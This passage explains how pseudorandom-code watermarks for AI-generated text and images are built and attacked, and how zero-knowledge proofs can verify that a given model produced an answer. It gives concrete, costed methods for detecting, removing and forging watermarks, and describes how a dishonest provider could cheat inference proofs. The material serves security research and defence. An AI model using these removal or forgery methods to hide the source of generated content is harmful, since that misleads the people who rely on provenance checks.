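The other way is to make G narrow, with g proportional to (log n)^2. There are then so many sparse checks to choose from that G is statistically close to random, and the planted XOR assumption is unnecessary. But s now has only g bits, so LPN has to hold for a very short secret. The proof therefore relies on a stronger assumption, subexponential LPN, under which attackers fail even with time of order 2^√g, which is polynomial in n for this g.

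The first version of the paper used the planted XOR assumption with a number of samples proportional to n, but a CRYPTO reviewer pointed out that a published theorem showed the assumption to be false in that range. Christ and Gunn reduced the number of samples, which avoided the problem and kept their results. They also found that their claims about detecting marks in long responses were wrong, because the errors in one block of text could depend on the codewords in earlier blocks. They fixed this by adding a fresh random pad to each codeword.

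### From codewords to text

The program puts a codeword into text by turning tokens into bits, as the earlier scheme did, and letting each codeword bit influence one bit of text. Suppose the model gives the next bit probability p of being 1, with p at most 1/2. If the codeword bit is 0, the program writes 0. If it is 1, the program writes 1 with probability 2p. When p is above 1/2, zeros and ones swap roles. The codeword bit looks like a fair coin, so the text bit is still 1 with probability p, and the output looks the same as the original model's. The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword and runs the checks on it, without knowing the prompt.

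The damage depends on how predictable the text is. The text bit agrees with the codeword bit with probability 1/2 plus the smaller of p and 1 − p. When the model is evenly split (p = 1/2), the two bits always agree. When p is 0.11, which corresponds to half a bit of entropy, they disagree 39% of the time, so a check of weight 3 passes with probability only 0.505 even before anyone edits the text.

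Christ and Gunn prove that, if the model's output has enough entropy, the watermark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below 1/2. At a rate of 1/2, nothing of the codeword remains. A long response contains many codewords, so the detector can also work from an excerpt.

Deletions are harder, because removing one bit shifts everything after it, so the checks are applied to the wrong bits. Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a block of T random bits whose majority equals that bit. In a random block, one value typically outnumbers the other by around √T, which is enough for the majorities to stay correlated with the codeword after random deletions. The resulting watermark tolerates random deletions at any constant rate below 1, but only under the added assumption, roughly, that the text has high entropy and does not repeat words too often.

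### From codewords to images

These codes are better suited to images. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random numbers drawn from a bell curve centered at zero and gradually turns them into a picture. Gunn, Zhao and Song adapted the code to such models in 2024. Their program draws the numbers as usual, keeps their sizes, and sets each sign according to a codeword bit. Half of all draws from this bell curve are positive, so if the codeword looks random, the starting noise looks like ordinary noise. To check an image, the detector runs the model approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then reads off the signs.

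Each sign is as random as a fair coin toss, so low entropy is not a problem. The list has a fixed length, so edits to the picture cannot insert or delete entries. That length depends on the model. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) gives it as 16,384 (2^14) numbers for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 65,536 (2^16) for the larger SDXL. A designer cannot make the code longer than the list without changing the model.

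### The strength at practical lengths

Christ and Gunn proved their results asymptotically and left several parameters open. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how secure the code is at practical lengths. They used 2^17 bits for text, which is 4,096 tokens at a generous 32 bits per token, and 2^14 bits for images, the length for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

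They describe three attacks. A key-recovery attack finds some of the secret checks, which lets the attacker detect the watermark. A weak-key attack also detects it, because a shortcut in the published key-generation procedures sometimes produces keys with visible repetitions. To remove the watermark, a noise-recovery attack works out which bits of a codeword the noise flipped, then adds further errors where they do the most harm.

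| Use | Check weight t | Highest noise the detector can tolerate | Security level set by designer | Key recovery | Weak keys | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 26.4% | 48 bits | 21.3 | 22.6 | 72.2 |
| Text | 7 | 13.7% | 107 bits | 51.6 | 43.4 | 73.6 |
| Text | 10 | 10.1% | 148 bits | 72.8 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Text | 14 | 7.4% | 202 bits | 100.0 | 93.7 | 73.4 |
| Images | 3 | 21.9% | 39 bits | 21.9 | 23.2 | 56.6 |
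| Images | 7 | 10.9% | 86 bits | 45.1 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

The last three columns give the base-2 logarithm of the estimated number of operations. At weight 3, an attacker can detect either kind of watermark with about 2^22 (four million) operations, which take a laptop moments. Detection requires much more computation at higher weights, but each increase in weight reduces the noise the watermark can tolerate. For the image scheme, the estimate stays below 2^46 operations at every weight that Wang and colleagues considered, and most of the scheme's original experiments used weight 3. The scheme's designers had also trained a neural network to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and it failed, even though a calculation of about four million operations can succeed.

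In the text scheme, the number of operations needed to remove the watermark hardly changes with t. A larger t goes with a longer secret s, which makes the noise harder to recover, but it also forces the designer to use less noise, which makes recovery easier. These effects roughly cancel, so making removal harder requires a longer code. Even at code length n = 2^24, removal takes at most 2^122 operations whatever the weight, so 128-bit security needs n greater than 2^24.

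A code of 2^24 bits corresponds to 524,288 tokens at 32 bits each, or about 932,000 tokens at the 18 bits that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments. In their introduction, they compare 2^24 directly with the 2^15 tokens that GPT-4.1 could produce in one response, which makes the gap look 512-fold. With both lengths in bits, the gap is 16-fold under their own convention of 32 bits per token. The code is still far too long for ordinary use, because a single response would have to contain at least 524,288 tokens, which is several novels' worth of text.

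The estimate for removal depends on design choices, though. If 10% of a codeword is noise and somebody changes 10% of the bits at random, about 18% end up wrong, because some changes undo the noise. An attacker who knows the noise can avoid those positions and reach 20%. A detector with room for 20% errors would still find the mark, but it would need sparser checks. Christ and Gunn also did not fix the constant that determines g, the number of columns in G, so Wang and colleagues borrowed a formula from the image scheme. A larger g would probably make the noise much harder to recover, but the code would rely more heavily on planted XOR. So 2^24 is the length needed under one reasonable set of choices, and other designs may do better.

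### Public and secret keys

All three attacks assume that the attacker has the public key. Wang and colleagues chose this setting because it would let anyone add a watermark while only a regulator could detect it. But a company that watermarks its own model can keep G and z secret, and then none of the attacks works as described.

Secrecy does not protect the sparsest version. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, point out that when checks have weight 3, an attacker can test every possible check against a collection of marked images and see which ones pass more often than chance. A code of 2^14 bits has about 2^39 such checks, so this attack is slower than the attacks on the public key but still quite practical.

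### Tests on real models

Wang and colleagues also ran their attacks, using 128 keys with 16 texts or images for each. For text, they used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writing 1,024 tokens at a time. They believe this was the first implementation of the Christ–Gunn watermark on a real language model. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 (temperature controls how random a model's choices are), the legitimate detector found no watermarks. At 1.4 it found them in 60% of texts, but the model had begun to mix languages, and at 1.6 and above the text was almost unreadable. These problems arose without any attack, because of the entropy problem in the earlier calculation.

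They therefore tested the detection attacks on text written at a temperature of 1.8, ignoring its quality. With checks of weight 3, the key-recovery attack recovered every key and then identified 61% of marked texts, with no false alarms. The weak-key attack identified all the marked texts.

The two attacks identified 93% and 96% of images with weight 3, again with no false alarms. The removal attack erased the watermark from 67% of 100 images when it could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, and from 96% when the limit was 16. The images are better targets than the texts because the image watermark works at normal quality.

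Wang and colleagues propose three defences:

- Choose longer codes and heavier checks, within what the model's output length and noise allow.
- Replace the key-generation procedure with one that almost never produces weak keys. It takes on the order of n^3 steps instead of n^2, but a company needs to run it only once per key.
- In the image scheme, add more noise, and give up the decoding method that recovers a hidden message, because that method works only if t stays small.

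The weak-key problem is therefore easy to fix, but the trade-off between tolerating noise and preserving secrecy comes from the sparse checks themselves, so removing it requires a different kind of code.

### The permuted codes conjecture

Every pseudorandom code before December 2025 had a quasipolynomial-time attack, because each hid a structure involving only about log n positions. Christ, Golowich and colleagues avoid small structures. They start with a publicly known standard code and disguise it with two secrets, a random reordering of the n positions and a random relabelling of the symbols at each position. To make a codeword, the encoder picks a random codeword of the standard code, applies both disguises, and replaces a constant fraction of the symbols with random ones. To decode, the key holder undoes the disguises and runs the standard decoder.

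The permuted codes conjecture is that the result looks random for any linear code with high dual distance, meaning that every parity check involves at least n^c positions for some constant c > 0. An attacker then has no sparse checks to find. If the conjecture holds in its stronger form, attackers need subexponential time, 2^(n^c) for some constant c, whereas quasipolynomial time was enough against the older codes.

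The evidence for the conjecture is encouraging but limited. The conjecture follows from an older one, the permuted puzzles conjecture, which cryptographers introduced for retrieving data privately from a server. Christ, Golowich and colleagues also prove that a batch of about log n codewords over a fixed alphabet is statistically random, so no amount of computing power can find a pattern in so small a sample. They show that the noise, the reordering and the relabelling are all necessary, because attackers can break some codes if the designer leaves out any one of them. But there is no reduction from a well-studied problem such as LPN, and they state the conjecture broadly to give other cryptographers a large target.

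Under the new assumption, the code tolerates worst-case edits. An attacker may insert, delete and replace bits wherever this does the most damage, up to some constant fraction of the length. The new code uses a binary alphabet, whereas the code Golowich and Moitra built for such edits in 2024 used an alphabet so large that each word of text would need more entropy than real writing has.

Its robustness also holds against an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power. A company could therefore publish its detector without making the mark easier to remove, though, as usual, the mark would no longer be undetectable.

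However, the construction tolerates only a small fraction of edits. The guaranteed edit tolerance scales roughly as α^7, where α is the text's entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides the tolerance by about 128. Creating codewords also requires the secret key, so the construction cannot let outsiders add watermarks that only a regulator can read.

### Edits under the older assumptions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, keep the public key and make no assumptions beyond Christ and Gunn's. They use a known method for turning edits into substitutions, which stretches a string by taking a random walk along it. At each step, the walk copies the current bit, then stays or moves on with equal probability. If two strings differ by k edits, their stretched versions usually differ in only about k^2 places, because the walks tend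 to realign after an insertion or deletion. The encoder runs this process in reverse on a Christ–Gunn codeword, and the detector stretches the text again before running the checks.

Because k edits can turn into k^2 substitutions, the code tolerates only up to n^(1−c) edits for a constant c, a share of the text that shrinks as n grows.

Huang and colleagues also improve the rate, the number of message bits per codeword bit. Their binary codes come arbitrarily close to a rate of 1/2, and their codes over larger alphabets come close to 1. A higher rate lets a watermark carry a message, such as a user number or a signature, in a shorter text.

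### Text with little entropy

None of this helps if the codeword is lost when it is embedded in the text. Ordinary writing has about one bit of entropy per word, so encoding each token as 17 or 18 bits leaves very little entropy per bit. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) embeds one codeword bit per token instead. A secret random function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's own distribution. If their bits differ, it writes the token whose bit matches the codeword bit. If their bits are the same, it picks one at random. Because the codeword bit looks like a fair coin flip, each candidate is equally likely to be chosen in either case, so the distribution of the text does not change.

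Suppose the output token had a probability of at most 1/2, meaning at least one bit of empirical entropy. The two candidates then differ with probability at least 1/2, and the secret function separates them half of the time, so the program can match the codeword deliberately in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, the token matches by chance half of the time. The overall match rate is therefore at least 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, compared with 1/2 for unrelated text.

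Mazor and colleagues prove that this is enough for detection if a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage have one bit of entropy, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Assuming LPN is subexponentially hard, the watermark then survives the substitution of nearly half the tokens, provided the tokens are chosen at random and each replacement depends only on the token it replaces, as with a crude synonym-swapper. Proving that it survives random deletions requires either a stronger code that nobody has yet built or the assumption that the embedding errors look random, which Mazor and colleagues call unrealistic for natural language. For worst-case edits, they need the permuted codes conjecture, and the tolerated fraction is again very small.

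The theorem solves the problem asymptotically, but its concrete guarantees are still poor. If every token had exactly one bit of entropy, the guaranteed error rate would be 3/8, and even a check of weight 3 would pass with probability only 0.508. With Christ and Gunn's cautious threshold, detection would take about 2^28 (270 million) tokens. A less cautious threshold would require far fewer, but checks of weight 3 are also the easiest for attackers to find.

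### Attackers who can query the system

Christ and Gunn's robustness theorem covers errors that do not depend on the key or on earlier codewords, but real attackers can collect marked outputs and may be able to submit text to a detector. For example, a contrived watermarked model could give an unmarked answer whenever the prompt carries the mark. Someone who cannot produce marked text would never see this behavior, so the model satisfies the weaker definition. But anyone could get unmarked text, without editing, by sending one of the model's answers back as a prompt.

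In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues prove that a slightly modified Christ–Gunn code is safe against attackers who have seen earlier codewords, and even against those who have the public encoding key. With suitable parameters, the detector recognises a codeword after an attacker changes less than half of its bits, whichever bits they choose. The researchers also build an ideal code, which withstands attackers who query the decoder as well. "Ideal" means that no efficient adversary can distinguish the real encoder and decoder from an imaginary pair in which the encoder outputs truly random strings and the decoder looks up which stored string is close to the submitted one.

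The ideal code tolerates changes to just under a quarter of the bits, the most possible for a code that carries a message. Its security proof assumes that LPN is subexponentially hard. For a version with a public encoding key, Alrabiah and colleagues also need the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a truly random function. These results cover only substitutions.

Lee and Chang note that Google lets the public check content for its SynthID watermark and has announced an interface for automated queries, and that Anthropic has announced one for its text watermarks. They study how access to detectors affects image watermarks, which are easier to remove than the coding theorems suggest. An attacker who runs the image model backwards can see the sign of each number in the starting noise, and so knows which direction to push the number to flip its sign. This requires no key and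 works even if the watermark is perfectly undetectable.

An earlier defence applied a secret rotation to the starting noise so that an attacker would not know which direction of perturbation to use. Lee and Chang show that an attacker who can submit a batch of queries to the detector can recover the rotation, which exposes every image made with it. Their own scheme uses a new rotation for each image and a long-term secret to hide the information needed to reconstruct it. They prove that no efficient attacker with batched access does noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large as the attacker's perturbation.

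This is a rare guarantee against removal, but it covers only changes of limited size to the starting noise, made by attackers who choose all their queries in advance. It is consistent with the theorem that strong watermarks are impossible, because the attacker in that theorem can replace the whole output.

### Forged watermarks

If a watermark survives editing, someone can edit a company's marked text into something harmful and claim that the company's model wrote it. Soundness does not prevent this, because the edited text is not independent of the key.

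Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, define a watermark as unforgeable if no efficient attacker can produce text that the detector accepts but that is far from every response the attacker has received. An ordinary digital signature would be too strict because changing a single character invalidates it. Lin and colleagues instead sign a hash that a verifier can compare with another text's hash to tell whether the two texts are close.

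The program writes the response in blocks and hides the signature of each block inside the next. The verifier extracts the signature, verifies it, and checks that the preceding block is close to the one the company signed. The signature needs only a collision-resistant hash function and a standard signature scheme. Hiding it in text so that it survives editing requires an ideal pseudorandom code, and therefore the assumption that LPN is subexponentially hard. The scheme tolerates substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which would shift the blocks. The text also needs enough entropy to carry a signature whose length is a constant fraction of the block's.

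A small edit, such as adding "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving the text close to the original. In such cases, the verifier can recover the company's original wording from the edited text and compare the two. This can show whether the original was generated with the company's key, but not which model generated it, because a company can use the same key with any model.

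## How a proof of model execution works

A watermark can tie a text to a company's key, but tying it to particular weights requires a proof that those weights, run on a given prompt, produce the given answer. Customers have reason to want such a proof because a provider could silently swap in a cheaper model, round the weights more aggressively than advertised, or return a cached answer. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that only contracts currently deter this.

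### The statement

The proposition to prove is:

The prover knows weights W such that C is a commitment to W, and y = f(x; W).

Here f is the model's architecture, x the prompt and y the answer. Everyone can see C, f, x and y. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the relation as f(x; W) − y = 0 and treats W as the witness, the private data that make the statement true.

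The proof has to establish that the prover knows suitable weights, because their mere existence would mean very little. A commitment is a short string, and there are far more sets of weights than short strings. Many sets therefore match any one commitment, and for almost any answer, some of them probably produce it. But if the commitment is binding, nobody can find a second matching set.

The commitment C is only a string, so a client also needs a reason to believe that it belongs to the advertised model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves runs of open models with about 32 billion parameters and relies on a public registry of commitments. Anyone can recompute an open model's commitment from its published weights. If the weights are secret, a client can tell only that an answer came from the same weights as last week's answers, or from the weights that an auditor examined.

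The prompt x must include everything the model read. Sable's client converts the text into tokens itself and must receive any instructions the provider placed before it, because a proof about a sequence with a hidden beginning proves a different statement. A provider that wants to keep these instructions secret can commit to them. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the provider commits to them separately from the weights, so it can change them without committing to the weights again.

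### Checking a product with one random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field F. In the simplest case, F is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with every result reduced modulo p. Every number in F except 0 has a multiplicative inverse.

Freivalds' check misses an error up to half the time if the random vector contains only zeros and ones. With random field elements, one vector is enough. Take p = 101 and

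A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Suppose a prover claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (10, 7), and computes:

- Br = (92, 126), which is (92, 25) modulo 101.
- A(Br) = (142, 376), which is (41, 73).
- Cr = (344, 787), which is (41, 80), where C is the claimed product.

The second entries differ by 7, which is the error of 1 multiplied by the second entry of r. The verifier would have missed the error only if that entry of r had been 0, which has a probability of 1/101. In general, each entry of r now has |F| possible values instead of two, where |F| is the number of elements in the field, so the chance of missing a wrong C falls from 1/2 to at most 1/|F|.

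For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the ordinary method. But the verifier still has to read all three matrices. One of them contains the weights, which the provider may want to hide, and reading the matrices is almost as much trouble as storing the model.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund and colleagues published in 1992, removes the need to read the matrices. It treats each matrix as a polynomial. A list of two numbers (a₀, a₁) defines the straight line a₀ + (a₁ − a₀)X, which equals a₀ at X = 0 and a₁ at X = 1. Likewise, a list of 4,096 numbers, each labeled by 12 bits, defines exactly one polynomial in 12 variables that has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals each entry at that entry's label. This polynomial is called the list's multilinear extension, and its value at other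 points generally depends on every entry.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 12 bits to index the row and 12 to index the column, so its extension has 24 variables. Ã, B̃ and C̃ denote the extensions of A, B and C. The claimed product C must be fixed before the verifier picks a random row point u and column point v, 24 field elements in all, and asks for C̃(u, v). If C differs from AB in at least one entry, the difference between their extensions is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 24. Such a polynomial is zero at a random point with probability at most 24/|F|, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

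This method is related to Freivalds' check, with vectors applied on both sides. The verifier draws 24 random numbers instead of 4,096, but the error bound rises from 1/|F| to 24/|F|.

It remains to check that C̃(u, v) has the value it should have if C = AB, which is

Σₖ Ã(u, k) · B̃(k, v),

where k runs over all 4,096 strings of 12 bits. The sum-check protocol lets the verifier check this sum without adding it up. A small case shows how. Let the two lists be (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), so the sum of products is 70, and let p = 101 again. The extensions are 1 + 2X + Y and 5 + 2X + Y.

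1. The prover adds the terms for Y = 0 and Y = 1, leaving X free, and sends g₁(X) = 17 + 28X + 8X². The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70, then picks a random X, say 3. Now g₁(3) = 173, which is 72 modulo 101.
2. With X fixed at 3, the prover sends g₂(Y) = (7 + Y)(11 + Y) = 77 + 18Y + Y². The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173, which is again 72, and picks a random Y, say 10. Now g₂(10) = 357, which is 54.
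3. The verifier evaluates the two extensions at (3, 10) and gets 17 and 21. Their product is 357, as it should be.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 71. It has to send a different quadratic in step 1, because the true one gives 70. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so with probability at least 99/101 over the random choice of X, the prover must then defend a false claim about a smaller sum. The same happens in step 2, and a claim that is still false in step 3 fails the check.

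The 4,096-term sum takes 12 rounds. A cheating prover escapes detection in each round with probability at most 2/|F|, which adds up to at most 24/|F| over all 12. The choice of u and v adds another 24/|F|, so the bound for the whole product is 48/|F|, or about 2^-55 in a 61-bit field and 2^-248 in a 254-bit field.

The prover sends only three numbers per round, 36 in all. At the end, the verifier needs one value of Ã and one of B̃, which it can get through the commitments without seeing the matrices.

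### Turning the model into integers

Language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, so every operation rounds its result. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a different total. Solberg notes that results change with the program and even with how many requests a server processes together. A proof needs one exact function, so developers replace the model with a version that uses only integers.

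The usual encoding multiplies a number by a fixed scale and rounds the result. At a scale of 1,024, the number 0.73 becomes 748, and −0.73 becomes p − 748. The proof therefore applies to the quantised model, which is a different function from the original. The provider also has to serve the quantised model, because a single different token can change all the later ones.

Solberg measured the loss of accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and compared it with the losses from two common ways of running the model in 8 bits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

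| Version | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Same top token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 5.151 | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 5.186 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| SmoothQuant INT8 | 5.231 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 5.580 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer model does almost as well as the original on the two tests, but its perplexity is 8.3% higher. Its top choice for the next token differs from the original's about one time in seven, so its long answers will usually be worded differently. About a third of the loss in perplexity comes from storing part of the attention computation in 8 bits. Other systems lose less, at least by their developers' measures. With FlashProve, Anthropic's system, the chosen token differed from its 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh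 and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss on two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

### Remainders and range checks

Multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scales. For example, 748 × 748 = 559,504, which represents about 0.53 at a scale of 1,024². To return to the original scale, the model divides by 1,024 and rounds. But division in a finite field differs from division with a remainder. Modulo 101, 7 divided by 2 is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108, which equals 7 modulo 101.

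*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to prove a division. To divide v by B, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, then proves that v = qB + r and that r lies between 0 and B − 1. Without the second proof, called a range check, the prover could pick any q and set r to v − qB.

The proof must check the size of the quotient as well as the remainder. Take v = 30 and B = 4 modulo 101. The right answer is q = 7 and r = 2, but if only the remainder is checked, q = 83 and r = 1 also pass, because 4 × 83 + 1 = 333, which is 30 modulo 101. The allowed remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 have matching quotients 58, 83, 7 and 32. Requiring q to be at most 24 rules out all of these except 7, because it keeps qB + r below 101, where it cannot wrap around.

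Wrap-around is a particular danger in small fields, which developers like because they make computation fast. Sable's prime, p, is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, about a quarter of p. Solberg therefore proves, for every step, that both sides of the equation stay below p. During development, a random search found inputs to one rounding step for which the true result was out of range but a false, in-range result satisfied all the equations. An extra bound now excludes those inputs.

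The committed weights need bounds too. Sable's argument assumes that each lies between −127 and 127, which anyone can check for an open model. A provider with secret weights would have to prove these bounds once for each model, and Solberg has not built that proof.

Every step needs such constraints, because a prover can assign any value to an unconstrained step. Frameworks tend to add more checks than necessary. Xue and colleagues' tool removed an average of 25.5% of the constraints from a range of small networks without admitting any new false solutions. Removing checks by hand is risky, though. If x + y = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10, a developer can safely remove either range check because the other one implies it, but removing both would allow x = −5 and y = 15.

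### Lookup tables for everything else

Activation functions and softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) involve exponentials and divisions that are awkward to write as polynomial equations. Since the inputs are now integers in a limited range, a developer can compute the output for every possible input in advance and publish the pairs in a table. The prover then shows that each pair it used appears in the table.

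Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, do this in two steps. A random number r combines each pair into a single value, input + r · output. Call the prover's values s₁, s₂, ... and the table's values t₁, t₂, .... The prover states how often it used each row, mⱼ, and proves at a random β that

Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ).

As a function of β, the left side has a zero denominator at β = −sᵢ for each value sᵢ the prover used. The right side has one only where −β is a value in the table. If the prover used a pair that is not in the table, the two sides are different functions and are unlikely to agree at a random β. The prover uses sum-checks to prove the two sums. The verifier must know the correct table, because a prover who could choose the table could choose the activation function.

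The argument can fail in a small field. Adding p copies of the same fraction gives 0 modulo p, so a prover who used a false value exactly p times could cancel its contribution to the sum. Solberg counts about 720 billion lookups for a 16,384-token sequence, more than 300 times p, so Sable splits them into batches of at most 2^30 and keeps a separate count of the table rows used in each batch. One proof covers all the batches.

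A proof of softmax combines several of these tools. The model subtracts each attention score from the largest score in its row, looks up the exponentials, adds them, and divides by the total using a table of reciprocals. The prover must show that it used the largest score. In Sable, the prover identifies that score's position, which proves that it occurs in the row. The exponential table has no entries for negative differences, so if another score were larger, its lookup would fail. Liang and colleagues keep their tables small by splitting the difference into digits, looking up an exponential for each digit, and multiplying the results.

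### Linking the layers

The proof works backwards from the model's output. At each layer, the verifier starts with a claim about the value of the layer's output polynomial at one random point. A sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer's input at another point and a claim about its weights at a third. The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the same procedure applies again. Liang and colleagues have the verifier check that the claim about each layer's input is exactly the one that the previous layer's proof supports. Without this check, a prover could give a valid proof for each layer even if one layer's output didn't match the next layer's input.

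At the bottom of the network, the verifier can check the remaining input claim directly, because it concerns the prompt. For the claims about weights, proof systems use a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover open the value of the extension at a single point and prove it correct. With a simple hash commitment, the prover would have to release all the weights to open it. Liang and colleagues build their polynomial commitment from a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Sable's uses only a hash function and an error-correcting code. The prover encodes each column of weights with redundancy, so that any change would affect many positions, and the verifier inspects 153 positions chosen at random.

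### Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash

In the protocol above, a live verifier chooses the random numbers. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 of them, so a live exchange would be very slow, and it would convince only the person who took part. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of the proof so far. The prover can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later by recomputing the hashes.

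The method works because the prover has to fix each message before learning the challenge that tests it. If a developer leaves part of a message out of the hash, the prover can choose that part after seeing the challenge. In the earlier example, suppose the first challenge did not depend on g₁, so a cheating prover knew in advance that X would be 3. The prover could claim a sum of 71 and send 58 + 48X + 8X². At 0 and 1, this gives 58 and 13 modulo 101, which add up to 71. At 3, it gives 72, the same value as the honest polynomial, so the prover can complete the remaining steps honestly and the false claim will be accepted.

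In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore compute every challenge by hashing the statement, the weight commitments and all the preceding messages. They add that the hash may also include random numbers from a public source, but these cannot replace any of the other inputs.

Hashing also gives a cheating prover unlimited attempts. A live verifier would become suspicious after a few failed proofs, so an error of 2^-55 would be adequate. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can change a message slightly, compute the new challenge, and repeat until it gets a favourable one, without anyone seeing the failures. After Q hashes, its chance of success may be as high as about Q times the error. A thousand machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, can compute 2^55 hashes in about ten hours. Each attempt also needs some other arithmetic, but the margin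 is still far too small for a proof that should remain convincing for years.

A 254-bit field solves this problem but makes arithmetic slower. Solberg keeps the model's numbers in the 31-bit field and draws the challenges from larger fields built on it, with about 2^124 or 2^248 elements. Sable also increases the computation each attempt requires. The prover has to solve a hash puzzle, which takes about 2^30 tries, before it learns which 153 positions the verifier will inspect.

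The security argument for Fiat–Shamir usually relies on the random oracle model.

### What zero knowledge adds

A sound proof can still leak the weights. The sum-check polynomials are built from the secret numbers, so sending them openly reveals information about the witness, as Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jolt Atlas*. Sable has this weakness because each proof reveals a few more positions of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights by linear algebra. This does no harm with an open model, but a company that used Sable for a secret model would gradually reveal its weights.

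A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have convincingly imitated it without the weights, knowing only that the statement was true. The prover achieves this by adding randomness that cancels out in the verifier's checks. In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues add a random term to every row of the commitment and mask each sum-check polynomial. In Benno and colleagues' protocol, the prover instead sends commitments to the sum-check messages. It then mixes the hidden messages with a random set of messages that also satisfies the verifier, and shows that the hidden messages would have satisfied the verifier too.

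Some schemes have a limited supply of this randomness. According to Solberg, one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* removes the limit by using new randomness in each proof to cover every value that depends on the weights.

The zero-knowledge property keeps the proof from revealing anything beyond the statement it proves. That statement includes the answer y, so customers can still learn about a model from its answers.

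### Sampling

Most chatbots choose each token at random from the model's probabilities. If the provider chose the random numbers, it could generate many answers, return the one it liked best, and prove that the model had produced it. The random numbers therefore have to be part of the statement being proved, and the provider must not control them.

In Solberg's system, the client picks a random number and sends it with the prompt. The system hashes that number with the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings to get a seed, then hashes the seed with each token's position to get a random number u for that position. Suppose three tokens have integer weights of 5, 3 and 2, for a total of 10. If u is 62% of the way through its range, the program multiplies 0.62 by 10 and rounds down to 6. The first token covers 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7, and the third 8 and 9, so the output must be the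 second token. The prover shows this with range checks. If the settings call for the most likely token every time, the prover instead shows that no other token has a higher score.

A provider could still refuse to answer until a new seed gave a result it liked. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or reveal their random number only after the provider has promised to answer.

A proof also needs to cover where the answer ends. Otherwise a provider could cut an answer short, because the first part of a correct answer is itself a correct sequence of tokens. Sable's statement requires the answer to end with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. FlashProve checks neither sampling nor stopping, and by default each of its proofs covers a single token.

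### One pass for a whole transcript

A model that writes 500 tokens in answer to a 1,000-token prompt runs once for each new token. Proving each run from scratch would mean processing 1,000 tokens, then 1,001, and so on up to 1,499, or 624,750 in total. But once the answer exists, a single run over 1,499 tokens is enough. (No later token depends on the last one, so it does not need processing.)

This works because attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position can use only itself and earlier positions. Later tokens therefore do not change what the model computed at earlier ones, so one run over the complete text gives the same scores at every position as generating it token by token. The prover then only has to show that the next token at each position was the right choice.

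*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove the whole transcript of an AI agent, including several rounds of model output and tool use. Separate proofs show that the tool results are authentic. On GPT-2 with 512 tokens, its prover was 767 times as fast as an earlier system that proved one token at a time.

The shortcut requires the whole model to be causal, including its rounding. If the rounding scale depended on the largest value computed across the whole text, a later token could change the scores at earlier positions. In zkAgent, the scales depend only on the weights. In Sable, they can vary by position, but each depends only on that position and earlier ones.

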